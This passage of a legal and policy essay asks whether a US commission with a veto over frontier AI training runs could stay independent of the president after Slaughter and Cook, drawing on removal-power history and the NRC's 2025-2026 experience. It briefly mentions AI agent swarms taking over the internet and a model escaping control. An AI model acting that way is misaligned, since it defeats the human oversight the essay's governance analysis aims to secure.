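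But Roberts relied on the early banks to explain why the Constitution allows the protection, and mentioned those features in explaining what "cause" means. Independent funding did not save the removal protection for the consumer bureau's director in *Seila Law*. A committee with private members that could refuse permits would still be acting against companies under a federal statute, which is how *Slaughter* identifies executive power.

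An exact copy of the early banks would also be quite different from a protected commission. The banks' independence came from directors whom private stockholders chose. The president could remove the five directors he appointed to the Second Bank. If Congress followed that model, private owners would control the compute veto instead of the president. The most likely owners are the leading AI developers, which want permits or want to deny them to competitors.

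Thomas's account of the First Bank suggests a closer parallel. Hamilton defended the bank as a body that managed only its own property, so it could refuse to lend its money but could not stop anyone from borrowing elsewhere. A chartered corporation that owned chips could likewise refuse to rent them out for a dangerous run without using any governmental power, but it could not stop a developer from doing the run in its own data centre.

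### Finding an early precedent for licensing

The Congressional Research Service suggests that the Court may look for founding-era analogues when it considers other protected officials. *Cook* helps a drafter here, because Roberts required the modern institution to share its predecessors' principles, not their exact form. A commission's lawyers could state the principle broadly, as a rule that Congress may keep a power from the president when every president will be tempted to misuse it for short-term advantage, and licensing an ally's training run would be such a misuse.

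They could also cite the steamboat statute of 1838. After a series of deadly boiler explosions, Congress required regular inspections and had federal district judges appoint the inspectors. This is an early example of federal control over a dangerous technology in which the president did not choose the inspectors.

The example offers limited support for an independent AI commission. Congress passed the statute almost fifty years after the First Congress met, which is late for a founding-era precedent. The Constitution expressly lets Congress assign the appointment of inferior officers to judges, so the arrangement does not show that anyone thought principal officers could be independent of the president. The inspectors also checked hulls and boilers rather than deciding how much danger the country should accept from a new kind of machine. At most, the statute might support some independence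 for the technicians who inspect data centres.

The broad principle, by contrast, would cover too much. Presidents are also tempted to misuse broadcast licences and competition lawsuits, and the Court has just given them control of the FTC. If fear of political interference were enough to justify independence, little of *Slaughter* would remain. Barrett and Sotomayor can fairly ask why that fear justifies independence for monetary policy alone, and the only answer in *Cook* is that the founders acted on that fear when they created banks. Even if a later Court finds that answer inadequate, an AI commission may not benefit, because the Court could remove the inconsistency by ending the Federal Reserve's exception, as Thomas wanted, instead of extending it.

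### Giving the veto to the Federal Reserve

Congress might not need a new exception if it gave the compute veto to the Federal Reserve's governors, whose protection the Court has already upheld. Some of their powers are only loosely connected with interest rates. The board regulates debit-card fees, can fine banks $1 million a day for breaking its reporting requirements, and can ban individuals from working in banking. Congress has added to the board's powers since 1913, and the Court upheld the governors' protection with all of them in place. Supporters could also argue that AI affects employment and prices, which the Federal Reserve must already consider.

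Roberts seems to have anticipated this move. In a footnote he wrote that the ruling does not suggest Congress could give the Federal Reserve more regulatory powers that are "attenuated from monetary policy". He left the question open, but the warning is plain. A decision to refuse a training run because the model might help someone build a weapon has no direct connection with the money supply. If an effect on jobs and prices were enough, Congress could also give the Federal Reserve control of energy permits and trade policy. Barrett asked whether all of the Federal Reserve's present powers are close enough to monetary policy, or whether the Court had simply accepted them because they already existed. The second explanation could not support a compute veto, because the veto would be a new power.

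A narrower power would have a better chance of qualifying for the exception. Congress could let the board restrict bank loans for very large data centres on the ground that a collapse in AI investment would endanger the banks. That is much closer to the board's present work, but a company that used its own cash or raised money by selling shares would escape the restriction.

The attempt could also damage the Federal Reserve. Cook has argued that the president wants to remove her to force interest rates down. If the board also decided who could train the strongest AI models, presidents would have a second strong reason to seek control of it. A developer refused a permit would have a reason to challenge the governors' removal protection in court. If the Court struck down that protection and left the rest of the law in place, the president would gain control of monetary policy as well. The law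 could instead say that the veto ends if the Court rules against the protection, which would protect the Federal Reserve but leave the country without a compute veto.

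## Should an elected president control such a commission?

*Slaughter* and *Cook* settle what US law allows today, but not whether an elected president should control a compute veto. That question still matters to countries that are free to choose and to Americans who hope a later Court will rule differently. Supporters of presidential control make a constitutional argument, known as unitary executive theory, and several practical arguments about elections, emergencies and captured regulators. A person can accept either kind of argument without accepting the other.

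### The constitutional argument

The theory has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The Constitution vests all executive power in one president.
2. The president must take care that the laws are faithfully executed.
3. A president can control the people who execute the laws only by being able to dismiss them at will.
4. Congress therefore may not protect those people from dismissal.

If the premises hold, the conclusion covers a compute commission, because a body that refuses permits under a statute is executing that statute.

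Article II of the Constitution opens by vesting "the executive Power" in a president. In his opinion for the Supreme Court in *Slaughter*, Chief Justice Roberts treats this as a deliberate choice. After independence, most states had weak governors who could act only with a council's consent. At the Constitutional Convention of 1787, Edmund Randolph warned that a single executive would be "the foetus of monarchy". James Wilson answered that a single executive was the best safeguard against monarchy, because the public could hold one person responsible.

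Alexander Hamilton argued for a single executive in *The Federalist*, a series of essays in favour of ratifying the Constitution. In No. 70 he wrote that having several people at the top tends to "conceal faults and destroy responsibility", since each can blame the others. In No. 72 he called the officials who manage executive business the president's "assistants or deputies". His objection in No. 70 would apply to a commission that split three to two over a training run, with each side blaming the other for what followed.

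Justice Sotomayor accepts that there is only one president but objects that nothing in the Constitution's text gives that president a power of dismissal that Congress cannot limit. Most offices exist only because Congress created them, and Parliament often restricted the English Crown's power to dismiss even senior officers. Her dissent cites research by the legal historian Jed Shugerman, who found that the Crown could not dismiss the holders of many high offices in England. *The Executive Power of Removal* (2023), by Aditya Bamzai and Saikrishna Prakash, supports the majority on other points but concedes that Parliament could override the usual rule that officers served at the Crown's pleasure. It would be strange if the founders had, without saying so, given a president more power over officials than the king had.

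Julian Mortenson, in *Article II Vests the Executive Power, Not the Royal Prerogative* (2019), argues that "executive power" meant only the authority to carry out laws, not a bundle of royal powers. If he is right, a president cannot claim a removal power inherited from the Crown. But his argument would not refute the narrower claim that anyone who must carry out the laws has to control the people who help. This part of the dispute is about what readers in 1788 understood by "executive power," so better historical evidence could change the answer.

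The disagreement over the president's duty to take care that the laws are faithfully executed is more legal. Roberts followed Taft's reasoning in *Myers* that the duty implies control over subordinates. Sotomayor replied that the clause imposes a duty and grants no power. Shugerman and two co-authors trace "faithful execution" to English legal language that limited officials' discretion, much as the law limits a trustee's. A for-cause removal statute is also a law the president must execute, unless it is unconstitutional, which is the point in dispute.

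For-cause removal also lets a president dismiss a commissioner who neglects the job. *The Three Permissions* (Jane Manners and Lev Menand, 2021) argues that in the founding era a fixed term normally ruled out early dismissal, so a list of causes gives the president a power the office would otherwise lack. An 1820 statute fits this reading. It gave many officials four-year terms "but" made them removable at pleasure, a qualification Congress would hardly have needed if every fixed term already allowed dismissal.

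Suppose a compute statute requires training to be "acceptably safe", and a reasonable commissioner could either grant or refuse a particular permit. Either decision would faithfully execute the law, so the president's duty to ensure faithful execution does not require the president to choose between them. A president who wants to make that choice needs another justification, usually that voters elected the president.

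### Whether control requires dismissal at will

James Madison described a "chain of dependence" in which the lowest officials depend on their superiors, the superiors on the president, and the president on the public. Dismissal at will is the simplest way to maintain this chain. Ulysses Grant wanted Congress to repeal an 1867 law that required the Senate's consent to most dismissals, and he asked what faith a president could have in officials "forced upon him".

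Zachary Price, a law professor who finds a milder version of the theory persuasive, argues in Notice & Comment's *Legal and Practical Independence after Slaughter and Cook* that a president can have adequate control without the power to dismiss officials. Price considers it enough if someone in the chain of command can override an official's decision, or give a binding order and punish disobedience. These methods may give the president more control than dismissal would. If a commission refused an ally a permit, a president who could only fire its members would have to wait for new members to reverse the refusal, while one who could override it could issue the permit the same day.

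Under Price's version, commissioners would therefore keep their jobs, but the president could still control the veto. Price thinks that having to overrule the experts makes a partisan decision more politically damaging, but the damage may be small. Point of Order's *The Unitary Executive (Part 9)*, from a blog series critical of the theory, notes that a statute required presidents to give Congress their reasons for removing inspectors general, who investigate waste and abuse inside agencies. President Trump fired 17 of them without complying. In any case, Price concludes that under *Slaughter*, the president must be able to fire agency heads at will, whatever other controls the president has.

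### What Congress decided in 1789

The best historical support for at-will removal comes from the First Congress. In 1789 the House of Representatives spent days debating how a secretary of foreign affairs could be removed. Some members thought the Senate had to consent, as it did to appointments, and others thought Congress could choose any arrangement. A small group believed impeachment was the only way. Madison led those who held that the Constitution itself gave the power to the president.

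Under the draft bill, the secretary was "to be removable by the President". Madison's allies came to worry that these words would suggest Congress was granting the removal power, so the House replaced them with a clause about who would keep the department's papers whenever the president removed the secretary. The new wording implied that the president already had the power. Congress took the same approach to the War and Treasury departments, and lawyers came to call the result the Decision of 1789.

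Roberts reads this as a ruling by people who knew the Constitution's authors or, in several cases, had helped write it. Madison told the House that the legislature had "no right to diminish or modify" the executive power. Chief Justice Marshall later described the president's removal power as fixed in the Constitution. Roberts reasoned that if removal is part of the executive power, Congress cannot restrict it, just as it cannot restrict pardons.

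Sotomayor answers in her dissent that the House was deciding whether the Senate had to agree to a dismissal, and never voted on whether Congress could limit the grounds for one. Shugerman, in *The Indecisions of 1789* (2023), describes how Madison's side first defended the original wording and then reversed course, leaving a vague clause that members could support for different reasons. Prakash's 2006 conclusion is more damaging for the majority because he generally favours presidential power. He found that the decision did not endorse the view that Congress lacked authority to modify the removal power.

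The record therefore supports Taft's result in *Myers*, where the Senate wanted a share in the dismissal, better than it supports Roberts's in *Slaughter*, where Congress had only limited the reasons for dismissal. Both sides also quote Madison on the Comptroller of the Treasury, who settled claims on public money. Madison said that an official whose work resembled a judge's should perhaps not serve at the president's pleasure, but he proposed a fixed term "unless sooner removed by the President", so Roberts has the stronger argument on this point.

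Early practice also does not clearly support either side. The Sinking Fund Commission, which bought back government debt, had five members, including the vice president and the chief justice. Roberts thinks the president could have removed those two from the commission, though not from their main offices. Sotomayor points out that no president ever tried, and that a president could not have appointed another chief justice to fill the vacant seat. Thomas Jefferson, as president, wrote that he had no right to interfere with the Comptroller's decisions.

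In *The President and the Administration* (1994), Lawrence Lessig and Cass Sunstein concluded from such examples that the founders separated truly executive tasks, such as foreign affairs, from ordinary administration, which Congress could organise more freely. But they thought that modern agencies make so much policy that there are now good reasons for strong presidential control. Sunstein's present support for an independent AI commission is compatible with that view if AI is a special case.

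The two sides also disagree about what later practice can prove, which is a question of legal method that more documents will not settle. Congress created its first regulatory commission with for-cause removal in 1887, and Sotomayor cites 140 years of presidents signing such laws. Roberts replies that in 1983 the Court struck down a procedure that let one house of Congress cancel executive decisions, even though Congress had put it into nearly 300 provisions over 50 years.

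Even if one side were entirely right about the history, a country writing a new constitution would still have to decide where to put a compute veto. People can agree on every historical fact and disagree about how to rank accountability to voters, continuity and impartiality. Roberts and Sotomayor both value accountability, but Sotomayor thinks legislators may weigh it against continuity and impartiality, while Roberts thinks the Constitution has already made the choice.

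### Can voters punish a bad decision?

The democratic case for presidential control is that voters can remove a president but not a commissioner. If a regulator who answers to the president lets a company train a dangerous model, the public knows whom to blame. Commissioners serve for years, and few voters recognise their names.

Elena Kagan argued for presidential control in *Presidential Administration* (2001), nine years before she joined the Supreme Court. She defended President Clinton's practice of publicly directing agencies and taking responsibility for the results, which she thought made government more effective and easier for voters to judge. She thought it would be improper, though, for a president to get involved in agencies' decisions in individual cases. She also thought that the Constitution did not require presidential control and that Congress could choose to insulate an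 agency from it, and in 2026 she joined Sotomayor's dissent.

Setting the threshold for a compute veto is a policy choice about how much risk the country should accept, and voters might fairly expect to influence that choice. Granting one company's application is a decision in an individual case, which is where favouritism would occur. Kagan's argument supports presidential influence over the threshold much more than over the permit.

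Presidential control can also make responsibility harder to trace. Point of Order notes that Congress can question the head of an agency, who can then say the decision was the president's. Congress can't call the president to testify, and presidents of both parties have claimed that their senior aides are exempt as well. The blog's example is the Biden administration's plan to forgive about $430 billion of student debt. The education secretary formally made the decision, but everyone assumed it came from the White House, and Congress made little effort to find out who had actually made it. A commissioner who had voted to approve a suspicious training run could not so easily attribute the decision to the president.

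Elections also give voters little control over individual permit decisions. Voters choose a president for many reasons, and a single permit is unlikely to be one of them. They may be unable to judge the decision because the safety case may be secret, and a president in a second term does not face them again.

Supporters of presidential control can reasonably argue that insulating an agency from the president tends to increase Congress's power over it. Kagan made this observation in 2001, and the Supreme Court quoted it in *Slaughter*. A compute commission would need money and political support from Congress, and a committee chair whose state or district has a large data centre might expect favours in return. For people who mainly fear a single leader with exclusive control of AI, this is still an improvement, since no one legislator could command the commission, but it would not free the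 commission from politics.

### Speed, emergencies and negotiations

Hamilton also valued a single executive for "activity, secrecy, and dispatch". George Washington had complained of constant delay when committees of the Continental Congress tried to run the Revolutionary War. A five-member commission that must read a safety case, hear objections and vote will be slower than one official deciding alone.

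A president's ability to decide faster than a commission matters little for most training runs, because developers plan them long in advance. If a commission learned late of an unlicensed run in a very large data centre, it might have to act within days, but the urgent decision would be to stop the run. A statute could let the president, or any single commissioner, halt a run for two weeks unless the full commission voted to extend the order. A president could misuse this power to harass a rival briefly, but could not use it to approve an ally's run.

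Some AI emergencies would also fall outside the commission's authority. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet (Boak, 2026, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*). Such agents would already be running, so a veto over new training runs would not stop them.

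Presidents have a better claim to control on diplomatic grounds, because they negotiate with other countries. Boak reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that same weekend that the companies would need the government's help with international coordination. If a president promised a foreign government that the United States would hold back its largest runs, an independent commission could approve one the next month and ruin the agreement. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring the commission to refuse any run that breaches an international commitment. Congress should be more cautious about letting a president require an approval on foreign policy grounds, because a president could call almost any run by an ally necessary to compete with China.

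### Who removes a captured commission?

For-cause removal protects bad commissioners as well as good ones. William Humphrey, whose dismissal led to the 1935 precedent, is an awkward example for supporters of independence. Justice Gorsuch recounts in his *Slaughter* concurrence that Humphrey got his FTC seat through party loyalty and perhaps through close ties to Northwest lumber companies, to which an FTC investigation had brought bad publicity. Humphrey publicly called the agency an instrument of oppression, and Roosevelt understandably wanted to replace him.

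An AI commission would be unusually exposed to capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. It would deal with a handful of very rich developers that know far more than it does about their own models. Mukunda (2026), in *AI has no future without credible regulation*, contrasts the $1.5 million that a researcher might earn in industry with a government salary of $150,000. Commissioners and staff who hoped to move to industry would have a reason to please a future employer. A commission that refused every permit except the leading developer's would create the exclusive lead that the veto is meant to prevent. A president who could remove commissioners at will could dismiss them all in a day. Without that power, and with terms staggered like the NRC's, a new president might have to wait 29 months to appoint a majority.

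The same delay would occur if the commissioners were honest but the public thought they were wrong. They might refuse nearly every run out of excessive caution, and voters who disagreed would have nobody to vote out.

However, presidential control does not reliably prevent capture. Mukunda's examples of captured regulators include the Federal Aviation Administration, which Boeing lobbied for looser oversight before two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Price lists that agency among those without legal independence, so presidents could have replaced its leaders, but they did not prevent the failure. Mukunda also worries about presidents influenced by campaign contributions or personal favours. A company that wants a permit needs to win over only one person if the president decides, rather than three members of a commission.

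Mukunda also argues that developers need stable rules because they invest over many years. He thinks they can plan around a rule they dislike, but not around one that changes with every president. Price doubts that commissions offer this stability, because policy at the FTC and similar bodies has long changed with the party in power. The stability argument is therefore weaker than the argument about favouritism, which depends on who can interfere with a particular application.

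### A check that the president commands

Most arguments for presidential control assume that an agency exists to help the president govern. Roberts ended his opinion by saying that a president needs the assistance of officers he can trust. That is sensible for officers who carry out the president's programme, but the compute commission has a different job when the applicant is the army, an intelligence agency or a friend of the president. It must then be able to refuse what the president wants, which it cannot do if its members lose their jobs for refusing. A veto under presidential command could still restrain private companies that the president has no wish to favour, but not the president.

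A defender of the unitary executive can answer that other branches should provide the check. Roberts pointed out that the Court has ruled against presidents before, citing Harry Truman's 1952 seizure of the steel mills among other examples. The Court ended that seizure after about eight weeks, and the owners got their mills back. Courts are less useful against a training run, which may be finished in that time.

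The same problem of timing weakens the appeal to elections. Voters may have to wait up to four years to judge a president's decision, and they can do so only if the next election is free. It might not be free in the scenarios Davidson and colleagues describe, in which a leader uses AI to replace soldiers and officials who might refuse illegal orders. Elections therefore cannot be the main safeguard against a power that might be used to escape them, even though they can correct a bad tariff. Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, accepted a version of this point. He wrote that electoral accountability "cannot be the only thing" and quoted Madison's warning that the accumulation of all powers in the same hands is dangerous even when those hands are elected.

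Commissions can also make irreversible mistakes. Wrongly refusing a run might give a hostile country a lead that no later vote could undo, and wrongly approving one might let the model escape control. A president would not necessarily judge better, but these risks mean that the case for independence depends on how likely a president is to abuse the veto compared with how likely a commission is to use it badly. Reasonable people disagree about that comparison, and about how much ordinary error they would accept to avoid a small chance of losing democratic government.

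### A strong president as the guardrail

President Trump has argued for relying on the person in office. On 14 September 2026, after Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk called for more government oversight, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Boak). Scribner (2026), in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, counted this as his third rejection of AI safety rules in three days. Trump also said in the post that the government already had tremendous criminal and regulatory power over AI companies (The New Daily, *Trump*, 2026).

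Pierce Butler, a delegate to the Constitutional Convention of 1787, recalled that members had George Washington, whom everyone expected to be the first president, in mind when they decided how much power to give the office. But a statute that gives the president a compute veto also gives it to every later president, including those whom the Congress that passed it would never have trusted with it.

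Trump's record also shows that under presidential control there may be no general veto. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that his June 2026 order disclaims mandatory licensing of new AI models. Yet he says his administration has stopped Anthropic from doing bad or potentially bad things, and Boak notes that it temporarily banned one of the company's more advanced models. The ban may have been justified, but without published rules or an independent decision-maker, outsiders cannot easily tell a safety decision from a punishment.

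In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026), a law professor at Berkeley, treats the president's post as a warning. Gadinis points out that each leading proposal for an AI regulator would give power to an official the president can fire. Gadinis would instead have an independent private board write safety standards and outside auditors check whether developers follow them.

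The model for an independent AI standards board is the international accounting board, which began in 1973 as what Gadinis calls a club of the profession. In 2001 it became a full-time body whose members had given up their ties to accounting firms, and more than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards. A similar board for AI could keep the president from writing the safety standard, but it could not forbid a training run, least of all one by the army. The accounting board itself reformed only after the Securities and Exchange Commission refused to recognise its rules, and the president can now dismiss that agency's commissioners too.

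## By what other means can a president control or bypass a commission?

A president can direct much of a commission's work without appointing a majority of its members, and can sometimes get a result without involving the commission at all. The NRC since 2025 is the best US example of both. For most of the second half of 2025 it had only three members, two of them Democrats, yet it lost staff, sent draft rules to the White House for clearance and worked on the new regulations that President Trump had ordered. Its members knew by then that he was willing to fire them, so their compliance is weak evidence of how commissioners with secure jobs would behave. But a president could use several of the same tools on a compute commission whose members were fully protected from dismissal.

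### The NRC from 2025 to 2026

On 18 February 2025 the president ordered all agencies, including the independent ones, to accept White House supervision of their rules, spending and legal positions. He complained in the order that the independent agencies exercised substantial executive power with too little accountability to him (Federal Register, 2025).

The president then issued a set of orders on nuclear power on 23 May. In the Federal Register's *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), he blamed the NRC for guarding against remote risks at great cost. Only two of the reactors it had authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation. He told it to reduce its staff, to finish revising its regulations within 18 months, and to decide any application for a new reactor within 18 months. Congress had already adopted part of this policy in the 2024 ADVANCE Act,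 when it directed the NRC to license efficiently and not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily.

Three weeks later, the president fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chair, in an email that arrived on the evening of Friday 13 June (Camacho, 2026, *How the NRC lost its independence*). Hanson said the email gave no reason (The Washington Times, 2025). A White House spokeswoman said organisations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction". No president had fired an NRC commissioner before, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*.

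| Date | Event | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | Trump takes office | 3 | 2 |
| 13 June 2025 | Trump fires Hanson | 2 | 2 |
| 30 June 2025 | David Wright's term ends | 2 | 1 |
| Late summer 2025 | Wright returns, Annie Caputo resigns | 2 | 1 |
| 4 December 2025 | Ho Nieh takes office | 2 | 2 |
| 22 December 2025 | Doug Weaver takes office | 2 | 3 |

Nieh took over Hanson's seat, and his term ends in June 2029 (NRC, *Chairman Ho K. Nieh*). Weaver's arrival (NRC, 2025) completed the Republican majority. If Hanson had stayed, the first Democratic seat to open would have been Bradley Crowell's, in June 2027. Firing Hanson therefore gave the president's party a majority about 18 months early.

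Caputo's resignation is harder to explain by party, because she was a Republican who had long wanted the NRC to relax standards she thought excessive. Camacho reports that at a meeting that summer, the head of White House personnel made clear to her that the energy secretary was in charge. She announced her resignation soon afterwards and cited family reasons, but two people with first-hand knowledge told Camacho that she left in protest or because she expected to be fired. Counting party majorities doesn't show whether commissioners who share a president's policy will also take his instructions.

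*Slaughter* has further weakened the commissioners' position. In *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), law professor Jud Mathews argues that the NRC is now an ordinary executive agency and that the *Cook* exception will not protect it. Ari Peskoe of Harvard was more cautious about the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, telling Clark and colleagues that the ruling did not explicitly end its members' protection from removal. The ruling did not explicitly end it for NRC commissioners either, but a dismissed commissioner would have to sue to find out whether the protection survives, and someone else already holds Hanson's seat.

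The NRC has meanwhile acted on the president's list. In July 2026 it proposed to drop the principle that radiation doses should be "as low as reasonably achievable", which the May 2025 order had told it to reconsider. In a September letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), senators counted 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents under revision. In November the NRC announced that its independent panel of safety advisers would concentrate on safety-significant issues, including reactor technologies that are "truly novel or noteworthy" (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026), a phrase from the president's order.

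A commission that agreed with the president would have acted in much the same way, and faster licensing is not in itself a sign of capture. At a May 2026 hearing, Sheldon Whitehouse, the senior Democrat on the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works, which oversees the NRC, accused the administration of unprecedented political interference. He also praised the agency for issuing its first commercial construction permit in nearly a decade, months ahead of schedule, and said the worst of the turbulence had passed. The committee's transcript, *Hearing to Examine the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Proposed Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), also records Nieh's assurance that the NRC makes its safety decisions independently of the Energy Department. Nieh had also rejected claims of interference when he appeared before a House committee, according to E&E News' *‘Not under attack’*.

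### Naming the chair and surrounding the staff

Trump made Wright chair of the NRC in January 2025. That September, Wright told senators that Seth Cohen, an Energy Department lawyer, had said in a meeting that the NRC would more or less "rubber-stamp" reactors that the Energy and Defense departments had approved. Wright said he told Cohen that it would not. Someone else familiar with the meeting told Camacho that Wright had misdescribed a proposal for simultaneous reviews.

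On 8 January 2026 the president replaced Wright with Nieh as chair. Camacho (2026), in *Trump replaces NRC chair as he remakes agency*, cites two people who said the choice had been nearly final for more than a month. No public evidence shows whether Wright lost the post because of his resistance. He kept his seat and vote. The president had changed who supervised the staff without dismissing a commissioner, so even perfect for-cause protection would not have stopped him. A statute could prevent this by letting the members elect their chair, as the first FTC commissioners did.

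The staff's leadership changed too. The NRC fired its executive director of operations. Its general counsel resigned, and her successor, David Taggart, came from the Energy Department, where he had briefly been acting general counsel. Taggart, the new executive director and Cohen now sit on a steering committee that proposes regulatory changes. Whitehouse called the committee a "covert commission within a commission". Adam Blake, whom the administration placed at the NRC under the May order, acts as a link to the energy secretary. Two Energy Department officials told Camacho that Blake has not told commissioners how to vote on any specific item.

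A president may be able to influence a commission through its staff, without controlling the commissioners. Commissioners depend on their staff to analyze applications, and most will not check the calculations themselves. Congress separated the NRC from the promotion of nuclear power because it thought one body could not honestly both promote and regulate the industry. A compute commission would face the same conflict if officials from a department that trains its own models helped run the staff that reviews safety cases.

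### Empty seats as a threat

From July until December 2025, the NRC mostly had exactly the three members it needs for a quorum. Its members called their situation unprecedented in a joint statement on 1 July, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC confronts “unprecedented position”* (2025). The president had not planned all of this. Wright, his own choice as chair, was out of office for about a month because his term ended before the Senate confirmed him for another.

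The two Democrats could outvote the lone Republican, but if the president had fired one more commissioner, the agency would have lost its power to act, including its power to license. Asked in September 2025 whether he could lose his job for rejecting a reactor design that the administration favoured, Democrat Matthew Marzano called it a "possibility", and his fellow Democrat Crowell said he could be fired on any given day, according to E&E News' *Dem NRC members warn they could be fired over safety decisions*.

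A president who wants new reactors has little reason to carry out that threat, because a commission without a quorum cannot approve them. That reason would not apply under a consent rule for training runs if the president's ally had already finished its run.

### White House review of rules

Since the early 1980s, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the president's executive office, has reviewed cabinet departments' significant rules before they take effect. Presidents exempted the independent commissions from this review until the February 2025 order. Every significant rule the NRC drafts now goes to OIRA first. The NRC told E&E News that the president decides if the two cannot agree.

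This has slowed the agency even where the White House wanted speed. Commissioners were ready in May 2025 to publish a draft rule that would regulate fusion machines separately from ordinary reactors. The draft went to OIRA in July and was still there in February 2026. The arrangement has also made the agency harder for the public to monitor. Whitehouse complained that commissioners' votes on rules, which once showed the public how they had reasoned, are no longer public. Opposition members of a compute commission would lose much of their value in the same way, because they could not explain a dissent on the public record.

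A compute commission would need rules to set the threshold, define a single training run and specify the tests in a safety case. A president who controlled the commission's rulemaking could delay or rewrite any of these rules. Individual permits should be safer from this control, because an order about one applicant is not normally a rule. But the NRC approves each design of cask for storing spent fuel by adding it to its regulations, which makes the approval a rule, and Camacho reports that the White House now reviews those approvals too. Congress could avoid this for training permits by stating that each one is an order, not a rule.

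Giving the veto to the Federal Reserve would not avoid the review either. The February order exempts its monetary policy but covers its supervision of banks, so the order would presumably also cover a power to license training runs.

### Budget control

After Congress votes money for an agency, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) releases it in portions and can assign each portion to a particular activity. Under the February order, OMB's director adjusts these portions to advance the president's priorities and, where the law allows, may forbid spending on particular activities. A president could use this to fund a compute commission's licensing office generously while leaving the commission no money to inspect certain data centres, without changing its legal powers or removing any of its members.

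Fees from AI companies, which Sunstein suggested, would help less than they seem to. The NRC charges reactor applicants by the hour. In the May 2025 order, the president told it to set deadlines and enforce them with fixed caps on those hourly fees. Once a review reaches its cap, the agency cannot recover the cost of further work, so it will be tempted to stop asking questions, especially about complicated applications. A statute that set the fees would protect the commission from such an order.

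Staff losses have a similar effect. Crowell told the Senate committee in May 2026 that the NRC had lost 510 employees, including senior specialists, in 16 months and hired 59. Nieh had said earlier in the hearing that the agency was still delivering because it worked smarter. Both statements can be true while the NRC is reviewing familiar reactor designs. A compute commission would have no familiar designs to review. If its statute deemed applications approved when a deadline passed, a staff shortage would turn a requirement for the commission's consent into a rule that applicants may proceed unless it objects in time.

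### Legal opinions and lawsuits

The February order also makes the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general binding on all executive branch employees. Employees need permission to present a different reading of the law as the government's position in regulations, guidance or court. Suppose the commission thinks a developer has split one training run into two to stay under the threshold. If the attorney general declares that the statute treats them as separate runs, the commission's staff must act on that view.

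A commissioner with for-cause protection might refuse. The president could then call the refusal neglect of duty, and a judge would have to decide whether a commissioner's duty is to the statute or to the attorney general's reading of it. Mathews thinks the courts offer some help. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes, so neither the NRC nor the president can rely on a reading that is merely plausible. But he warns that judges usually review a decision after an agency has made it and are not experts in difficult safety trade-offs. An unsafe reactor takes years to build, which leaves time for a lawsuit, but a training run may not leave enough time for one.

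The president's control over government lawyers adds to this advantage. The Justice Department conducts a federal agency's lawsuits unless Congress has authorised the agency to use its own lawyers. If an ally of the president sued the commission for refusing a permit, the department could concede that the refusal was unlawful and settle. It could also decline to seek a court order that the commission wanted against an unlicensed run. Congress can give the commission its own lawyers for both kinds of case, though the February order would still govern what they argue. Criminal charges would stay with the Justice Department, and the president could pardon executives who had broken the law for him.

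### Investigating the members

An accusation like the one against Lisa Cook can give a president cause to dismiss a member, and an investigation can put pressure on a member who stays in office. In January 2026 Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, disclosed that the Justice Department had served the central bank with grand jury subpoenas and threatened him with a criminal indictment over his testimony to Congress about building renovations. Powell called this a pretext and said the real reason was that the Federal Reserve would not set interest rates as the president preferred.

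Whatever the merits of that inquiry, a commissioner under investigation needs lawyers and time, and colleagues can see what happened. AI commissioners would be easy to accuse because the few people with the right expertise will often have worked for a developer, owned its shares or advised its competitors. Any gap in their financial disclosures would give an investigator somewhere to start. A strict disclosure check before confirmation would reduce the risk but make recruitment harder.

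### Moving a run outside the commission's jurisdiction

Reactors that belong to the armed forces or the Energy Department have long been exempt from NRC licensing. In May 2025 the president set out to extend this exemption to more reactors. Federal law gives the Energy Department jurisdiction over certain reactors under its control, including those "under contract with and for the account of" the department. In *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy* (Federal Register, 2025), the president formally found that advanced reactors under sufficient departmental control are for research as long as they sell no commercial electricity, and so fall within the department's jurisdiction. He also told the energy secretary to approve at least three reactors outside the national laboratories, aiming to start a chain reaction in each by 4 July 2026.

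A companion order, the Federal Register's *Deploying Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (2025), uses the same exemption for defence and for AI. It requires the army to start a reactor that the army itself regulates at a domestic base by September 2028. It also directs the energy secretary to use every available legal power to authorise privately funded reactors on department land that would power AI infrastructure.

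The order on reforming the NRC opened a route to the commercial market for reactor designs that the Energy or Defense departments have tested and found safe. The NRC must create a faster review process for these designs and consider only risks that the departments have not already addressed. NRC staff guidance from January 2026 lets the agency's experts observe the departments' work and ask questions. Stephen Burns, a former NRC chair appointed by President Obama, called the guidance a good thing but said the test would be what the NRC does with designs the departments have already approved.

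A president could bypass a compute veto by the same steps. The Defense Department could sign a contract with a friendly developer and declare the training run military research, and a company data centre could become a government facility for the run. Classification would keep the details from the commission. In the nuclear case, the NRC still has a decision to make, because a company needs an NRC licence before it sells power from the reactor. If a compute veto applied only to training, the commission would have nothing left to decide once the run had finished. Under a broad exemption, the developer could lawfully keep the model and sell it.

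Congress would have to decide how broad to make a national security exemption. A clause that exempted any training run "for national security" would exempt any run the president described that way. A narrower clause might cover only runs that use government-owned computers, produce models that stay on classified networks, and are disclosed confidentially to the commission's members. The army could still train a powerful model without the commission's permission, but the developer could not sell it on the market, and a commissioner who thought the exemption was being abused could alert Congress's intelligence committees.

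### Orders under emergency powers

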